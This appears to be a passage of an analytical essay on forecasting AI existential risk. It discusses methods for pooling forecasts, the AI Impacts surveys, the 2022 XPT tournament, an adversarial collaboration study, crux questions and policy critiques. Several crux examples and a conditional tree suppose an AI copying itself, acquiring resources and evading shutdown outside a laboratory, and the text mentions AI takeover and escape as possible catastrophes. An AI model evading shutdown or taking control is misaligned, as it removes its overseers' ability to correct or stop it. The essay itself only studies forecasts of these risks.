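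Weighting forecasters by track record has the same limit as ForecastBench, since nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction or events 50 years away. Among experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, near-term accuracy had no meaningful relationship with long-term risk estimates, so giving more weight to the more accurate experts would have little systematic effect on the pooled estimate.

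### Pooling before or after multiplying

When several people estimate the probability of each step in a chain, whoever combines their estimates can either combine the answers to each step and multiply the results, or multiply each person's answers and combine the products. Suppose three people estimate two steps. The first gives 10% and 90%, the second gives 90% and 10%, and the third gives 50% for both. Their products are 9%, 9% and 25%.

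| Rule | Pool each step, then multiply | Multiply for each person, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 25% | 9% |
| Arithmetic mean | 25% | 14% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 25% | 13% |

Here pooling the steps first gives the higher figure, because it combines one person's high estimate for one step with another person's high estimate for the other. In Bates's survey, pooling the steps first made the geometric mean of odds about eight times as high. Pooling the steps first can also give a lower figure, which may explain part of the gap between the superforecasters' direct answer on Carlsmith's argument and the product of their medians.

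To summarize what a group believes about the outcome, it is better to multiply each person's probabilities for the steps before pooling, since each product is one person's consistent view. Pooling each step first makes sense if different people are experts on different steps. Chip engineers' estimates could then get more weight on the cost of computing, and political scientists' on regulation, provided that everyone assumes the same earlier steps.

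The same issue arises when forecasters give an annual risk. Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% a year and another at 0.1% a year. Their average is 5.05% a year, which implies a 93% chance of a catastrophe within 50 years. Converting each estimate to a 50-year risk first gives 99.5% and 5%, which average to 52%. If we think one of the two people is right, 52% is correct. A few decades without a catastrophe would be strong evidence for the lower estimate, so our estimate of the annual risk should fall over time instead of staying at 5.05%.

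### A reanalysis of the AI Impacts dates

AI Impacts averages its respondents' probabilities for each year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tested how much this choice and others affected the 2023 results.

Averaging years instead of probabilities doesn't work, because a few people give enormous numbers. Respondents' estimates of how long it would take for full automation of labour to become 50% likely had a median of 70 years and a mean of about 784,000. The geometric mean of odds also fails, because in nearly every year many people's fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100%, which makes the pooled figure 0%, 100% or undefined. Replacing extreme values with limits such as 1% and 99% would avoid this, but the choice of limits greatly affects the result. With limits of about 10% and 90%, the geometric mean of odds roughly matches the arithmetic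 mean. Adamczewski considers such limits too strict, because the survey itself asked people when the chance would reach 10% and 90%.

That left the arithmetic mean and the median. Adamczewski chose the median because it gives the same curve whether one pools probabilities or years, though he had very low confidence that it was an improvement. He also merged the answers about tasks with those about occupations, giving each question equal weight.

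| Pooled forecast from the 2023 survey | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, arithmetic mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, arithmetic mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The date of 2116 given earlier for occupations is the survey's published figure, slightly later than the one in his table.)

The merged forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either separate forecast, because it uses the median instead of the arithmetic mean. The median rises quickly once the middle respondent's probability does, while people who still give a low probability hold the mean down. Merging alone could not produce the earlier date, because an average of two curves that are both below 80% in 2103 must also be below 80%. The 50% date moves from 2047 to 2073 mainly because of the merging, since switching from the mean to the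 median hardly changes the 50% date for tasks alone.

Adamczewski merged the two questions partly because separate dates let writers pick the one they prefer. Of 20 academic works that cited the survey, seven reported at least one of the dates: six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. A merged date would prevent this selection. But 2073 is a compromise between very different answers to two wordings, and weighting them equally is a choice. The merged date doesn't show which wording better captures what researchers believe.

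His other change, using curves that match every respondent's points exactly, made little difference to the pooled forecast. AI Impacts had fitted a type of curve that can't always pass through a respondent's three points, and in one case it turned a 90% chance into 99.98%.

He would rather report two dates and the range of opinion than a single year. In the merged data, the middle half of respondents put the probability of automation between 1% and 60% by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103.

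### When opinion covers many orders of magnitude

Estimates of extinction vary even more. In the 2022 tournament, 88 superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Some of them answered exactly zero, and the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. The 29 AI experts gave a median of 3%, and most of their answers were spread fairly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between one in 1,000 and near certainty. The eightfold difference between the two medians is much smaller than the differences within each group. For extinction by 2030, the AI experts' highest answer was roughly ten billion times their lowest.

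With answers like these, a pooled figure can depend on how the pooler treats people who probably didn't mean their number exactly. Suppose five of 88 people answered zero (an invented number). The pooler has to replace those zeros with a small positive probability before taking the geometric mean of odds. With the same answers, choosing one in a million instead of one in a quadrillion would more than triple the pooled odds.

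AI Impacts' December 2024 survey also shows wide disagreement about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a median of 10%, with a quarter of researchers giving 1% or less. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives a mean of 18.2% across all versions of the question. The 49% of respondents who answered less than 10% contributed at most 4.9 percentage points to that mean, so it would still be at least 13% if they had all answered zero. The mean therefore depends mostly on how many people are very worried and how high their estimates are.

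A pooled figure can also be one that nobody gave. Suppose 90 people put the risk at 0.01% and ten put it at 90%. The arithmetic mean is 9%, the geometric mean of odds is 0.03% and the median is 0.01%. Reporting the range of the middle half of the answers would leave out the ten high estimates, because both ends of that range are 0.01%. A chart of all 100 answers on a logarithmic scale would show both groups.

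## Can these figures be tested, and should decisions rest on them?

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction by 2100 in time for the score to be useful. Researchers have therefore tested forecasters on questions that can be answered sooner. They have also brought together people who disagree, to see whether argument brings their estimates closer together.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

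The Forecasting Research Institute tried both in its 2022 tournament, the XPT. From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. Over four stages, they made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. Each team also summarized its members' arguments in writing. The institute offered prizes for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

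Rewarding accuracy was harder for questions about 2050 or 2100, so the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will answer and score higher the closer they are. The idea is that if careful thought brings people nearer to the truth, the best way to predict other careful people's answers is to work out the truth yourself.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the medians below. A catastrophe is defined as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

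| Median forecast of harm caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, 16 superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| Extinction, 5 AI experts with the best reciprocal scores | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

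In both groups, the people who best predicted others' answers were much less worried than the rest. That would favour the low estimates if these reciprocal scores measured insight into the distant future, but they may partly measure how well people know their peers. Both groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

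Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suspect that participants looked for confirmation of what they already believed, since such distant questions carried little risk of embarrassing feedback. As evidence, they note that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only for the long term and overestimated how worried other people were.

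Overestimating other people's worry looks like a bias, but extreme long-range forecasts can arise without one. Anybody who expects the danger to come from AI that doesn't exist yet will give low probabilities for 2030 and high ones for 2100. The lack of convergence doesn't show that people reasoned badly either, because even people who reason well will stay far apart if their priors are very different and the evidence is weak.

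Arguments about AI risk can change the probability estimates of people who haven't heard them before. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard, where Soares argued that AI will cause extinction and Kestin put counterarguments to him. The average estimated probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

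These people chose to attend, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. But we would expect this pattern if familiar arguments have already had their effect. Most of the XPT's AI experts had presumably heard the case for danger many times, so hearing it again gave them no new evidence.

### How the forecasters did on earlier questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but that both groups badly underestimated AI progress.

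| What AI had achieved by mid-2025 | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

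The ratios are likelihood ratios in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. Multiplying them gives about 65, but all four results depend on language models improving faster than people expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. A combined ratio between 3 and 10 seems more reasonable.

The experts' advantage did not extend to climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic and the experts more so. In 2024, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes. The median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts who expect rapid progress in their own field will forecast well only when progress is rapid, and we can't tell from these results whether they know more or are just more hopeful.

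Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend algorithm. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favors algorithms that never predict sudden changes. Results on such questions can't show whether a person underestimates the chance of rare disasters.

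The more accurate forecasters were about as worried about the long term as the rest, so the results so far give no reason to prefer either the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

Even if the superforecasters had fully accepted the AI experts' view of how fast AI would advance, the two groups would still have disagreed about the risk of extinction. In a survey after the tournament, Hadshar reports, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1%, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. They had given 0.225% without that assumption. The AI experts' figure rose from 2% to 6% with the same assumption. The difference between the groups narrows only from about ninefold to sixfold. Most of the disagreement therefore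 concerns what happens once AGI exists.

### Eight weeks of argument between 22 people

Some readers of the tournament's results thought the two sides had not talked enough. In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller study, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned participants.

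For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
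| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Most of this small movement did not come from persuasion by the other side. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Excluding one who corrected a typing error, five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

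Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap either, because each group could list the other's main arguments. The sceptics stressed that extinction requires many things to go wrong and that killing everyone is hard. The concerned group replied that survival also requires many things to go right. Carlsmith and Soares had the same dispute over which outcome to split into steps.

Part of the gap came from the study's strict definition, which counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left civilisation running would not qualify. When the researchers asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. This reduced the difference in odds from 208-fold to 47-fold, which is still a large disagreement.

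The two groups almost agree about the risk from AI over a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI will cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI will outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI becoming the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. A sceptic who expects four centuries of warning can accept most of the concerned group's arguments and still give extinction this century a tiny probability.

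Sceptics also started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted evidence of AI behaving dangerously. These habits of thought would lead people to different priors on many subjects besides AI, and eight weeks is a short time to change them.

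It is also not unusual for opponents to finish an adversarial collaboration with most of their views intact. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) found that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could usually run an experiment to test their theories, but people who disagree about extinction can't.

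### Which questions would change people's minds?

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates for 2100. A crux has to be informative on average. A question about an event that would greatly change someone's view but almost certainly won't happen is a poor crux, because they will learn almost nothing when it doesn't happen.

Rosenberg and colleagues measured this as value of information. A person's uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is

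H(p) = −p × ln p − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

which is zero when p is 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. The value of a question is the amount by which the person expects its answer to reduce this uncertainty.

In one of their examples, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. Her uncertainty is 0.500 now, and would be 0.593 after a yes and 0.435 after a no. The weighted average is 0.35 × 0.593 + 0.65 × 0.435, or 0.490. She therefore expects the answer to reduce her uncertainty by about 0.010, or 2%. A reduction of that size was typical of the concerned group's better questions.

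Several popular questions had no value for the median person in either group. They included whether American economic growth would average 4% a year until 2030 and whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before deployment. For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics wanted to know whether superforecasters would become more worried, and concerned participants wanted to know whether leading alignment researchers would become less worried. Relying on those people's views is sensible if they respond to evidence, but it doesn't identify what the evidence would be.

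Another measure, value of discrimination, shows how much closer two people's forecasts should become once they learn the answer to a question. Suppose Alice now puts the probability of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and under 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so their disagreement will be resolved by 2030.

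The real participants had no such question. One of their best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. On average, learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, about 5%. The median sceptic gave a positive finding only a 1% chance, but such a finding would raise that person's estimate from 0.1% to 1%.

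Consistency limits how far sceptics could expect to move, as it did for Carlsmith. Someone whose probability is 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to reaching 1% later. Sceptics therefore expect little movement partly because they start low, which doesn't by itself show that they are unwilling to change their minds.

The study asked about one crux at a time, so it can't show how people would react if several surprising things happened together. Conditional trees cover such combinations. The Forecasting Research Institute says its conditional trees project uses AI experts' forecasts to build a tree of conditional probabilities that is as informative as possible about AI risk. The builder picks the question with the highest value of information, then picks a follow-up for each answer, because the best follow-up to a yes may be pointless after a no.

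In an invented example, a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 10%. The first question is whether AI will evade shutdown outside a laboratory by 2030, which the forecaster thinks is 25% likely. The forecaster would raise the estimate of catastrophe to 22% if this happens and lower it to 6% if it doesn't. If it happens, the next question that matters most is whether governments have imposed strict controls by 2035, but if it doesn't, whether AI is doing most AI research by then matters more.

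| Evades shutdown by 2030? | What happens by 2035 | Probability of this path | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Strict controls | 12.5% | 10% |
| Yes | No strict controls | 12.5% | 34% |
| No | AI does most AI research | 15% | 18% |
| No | People still do most of it | 60% | 3% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives the original 10%. The opening question should remove 7% of the forecaster's uncertainty, and the whole tree 16%. If a second forecaster fills in the same tree, comparing their answers shows whether they disagree about which path the world will take or about how dangerous each path is, and either way they will know which event to watch for.

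A tree takes a lot of work to build, since each extra level doubles the number of questions to choose. It also records only how people expect to react. After a surprise, they may decide the event was less important than they had thought, as many people do when AI passes a test they once considered decisive.

### The case against using these probabilities in policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think governments should not rely on such numbers. They argued this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) and reissued it in October 2026, adding that the estimates had become no more rigorous since. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel.

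Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on political legitimacy. They say a government that restricts what people may do, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification that doesn't rest on a controversial belief. A probability could provide that justification if it came from a suitable reference class or a trusted theory. They argue that neither exists for extinction through AI, so forecasters can only guess.

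Grossi (2025) adds that any estimate of doom is uncertain because we don't know which options people will have or which states of the world are possible. A forecaster can't assign probabilities to possibilities that nobody has thought of. Those possibilities could make AI safer or more dangerous, so this uncertainty is a reason for wider ranges but doesn't show that the true risk is low.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't make up for the lack of a reference class or theory, because no record could show skill at estimating tiny probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who always know an event's true probability, except that one never forecasts below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the two forecast different sets of events. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better Brier score,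 or about 100 million with a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

These numbers are so large mainly because the two people answer different questions, so luck hides a tiny difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels. For events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, the 1% floor costs its user an average of 0.01² / 3, or 0.000033, in Brier score per question. The standard deviation of the difference in score on one question is about 0.00058. Over n questions the total cost grows with n while luck grows only with the square root of n, and the better forecaster reaches a 95% chance of winning when

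0.000033 × n = 1.645 × 0.00058 × √n

which makes n about 800. So a test of several hundred rare events could detect this kind of exaggeration. It would not help much if the events were floods and election upsets, because skill at forecasting those may not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make that objection too, and it is the more serious one.

They also suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The tournament gives this some support, since 42% of its experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as a major danger, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Selection can make a group's average unrepresentative, but it doesn't show that the members are wrong, just as climate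 scientists aren't wrong merely because they worry about the climate more than most people do.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the scoring rules also inflate forecasts. A forecaster who isn't sure whether the risk is 0.01% or 5% will report something near the average, because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes giving a very low probability to an event that then happens. But the average is the right number to report for a decision, as the argument over Bates's simulated chains showed, so reporting it isn't an exaggeration.

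If Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is right, a government shouldn't use 3% or 0.38% in a cost-benefit calculation as though it were an actuarial estimate. They do endorse forecasts of milestones, because people can check the results and build up a record. But they warn that a milestone may mean less than its name suggests. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. Milestone forecasts also call for caution because, in the tournament, individual forecasters did no better on them than an algorithm that extends a trend.

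### A decision already implies a probability

Defenders of the forecasts reply that a government can't avoid taking a position on the risk. If it rejects a measure because the danger is too remote, it has judged the probability to be below some level, whether or not anyone writes the number down. For a measure that costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk of a loss L, the break-even probability is

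p = C / (r × L)

Suppose a safety rule would cost $100 billion and remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills 800 million people. If we value each life at $2.2 million, the rate implied by the institute's thresholds for AI-related harm, the loss would be $1,760 trillion, and the rule would break even if the probability of that loss were about 0.06%. A government that judges the rule by this calculation and rejects it is assuming that the probability is lower.

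| Cost of the measure | Break-even probability | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Same decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion, for the risk up to 2030 | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.35% | no |
| $100 billion, for the risk up to 2050 | 0.06% | 0.73% | 5% | yes, adopt |
| $10 trillion, for the risk up to 2050 | 5.7% | 0.73% | 5% | yes, reject |
| $10 trillion, for the risk up to 2100 | 5.7% | 2.13% | 12% | no |

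A disagreement of this size matters only when the break-even point lies between the two estimates, because a government then has to decide whom to believe. When both estimates lie on the same side, it can act without settling the argument. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying call for the same response, because both are far too high.

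The tournament's participants did something similar when the institute asked them to allocate resources. Hadshar reports that both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 extra researchers, although the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100. They may have thought work on AI was underfunded. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead only when they had to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending.

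This reply defends rough comparisons with a break-even point, but it doesn't answer the demand for justification. Narayanan and Kapoor can still say that nobody has shown that the risk exceeds 0.06%. They also warn that the method resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief worthwhile because the reward is infinite. If extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, the break-even probability falls towards zero and the comparison would justify almost any sacrifice. Putting a finite value on the loss avoids this, though people will disagree about the value.

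The fraction of the risk that a measure would remove is as uncertain as the probability of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, in which case no probability of catastrophe could justify it. One reader's reply to their essay seems right: if the risk can't be estimated, nobody can be confident that restrictions raise it. Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy changes the risk, which a single p(doom) can't show. It is also unclear what AI risk without any safety work would mean, because companies already try to make their products controllable. Pairs of conditional forecasts, such as the biosecurity experts' estimates with and without safeguards, are therefore more useful for policy than an unconditional figure, though they rest on the same kind of judgement.

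Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible, and that suit a range of estimates. The reader who raised the point about uncertainty agreed, but asked that the policies also be adequate if the risk is high. A policy chosen only because it does no harm if the risk is 0.01% may be far too weak if the risk is 10%. Policymakers can test a policy against both probabilities without claiming that either is correct.

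### Learning from smaller harms

Forecasters can't build a track record on extinction, but if AI disasters come in many sizes, they could build one on the smaller ones. In his column on p(doom), Harford sees this as an advantage of AIRO, whose AI forecasters also estimate the chance that AI causes the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People can observe such losses and score the forecasts. A track record on AI accidents and attacks would also be more relevant to the risk of extinction from AI than one on elections.

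A good record of forecasting small harms would be evidence of skill at forecasting extinction only if the two have related causes. Scientists can estimate the risk of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones because the same physical process produces both. Fraud with AI-generated voices could cost billions without showing whether a more capable system would try to take control. Small harms can also make a later catastrophe less likely, because people respond to them.

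The adversarial collaboration shows how uncertain people are about this. Rosenberg and colleagues asked forecasters how their estimates of existential catastrophe would change if AI killed people in two separate events by 2030, with a larger toll in the later one. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. The concerned group's median was 37% in ten-minute forecasts, well above its usual estimate, but 17% when forecasters had about an hour, which is below that estimate. Perhaps with more time people gave more weight to the chance that the deaths would frighten governments into acting. Scoring forecasts of small harms would still be useful for insurers, regulators and anyone else preparing for those harms.

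Harford also doubts that even accurate forecasts would necessarily improve decisions. People make predictions for many reasons, including small talk, attention and reputation, and only sometimes to decide better. He recalls a large maker of mainframe computers whose planners forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast might have been accurate, but they hadn't asked whether the demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the probability of extinction was 10% still wouldn't know whether to prepare for an engineered virus, a system that escapes control or a war over chips.

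He asks whether exchanging p(doom) estimates is a good way to start serious conversations about AI or a good way to avoid them. Headlines that give one number without its reasons probably help people avoid such conversations. The 22 forecasters started with the same kind of number, then discovered how much of their disagreement was about timing by examining the reasons for it.
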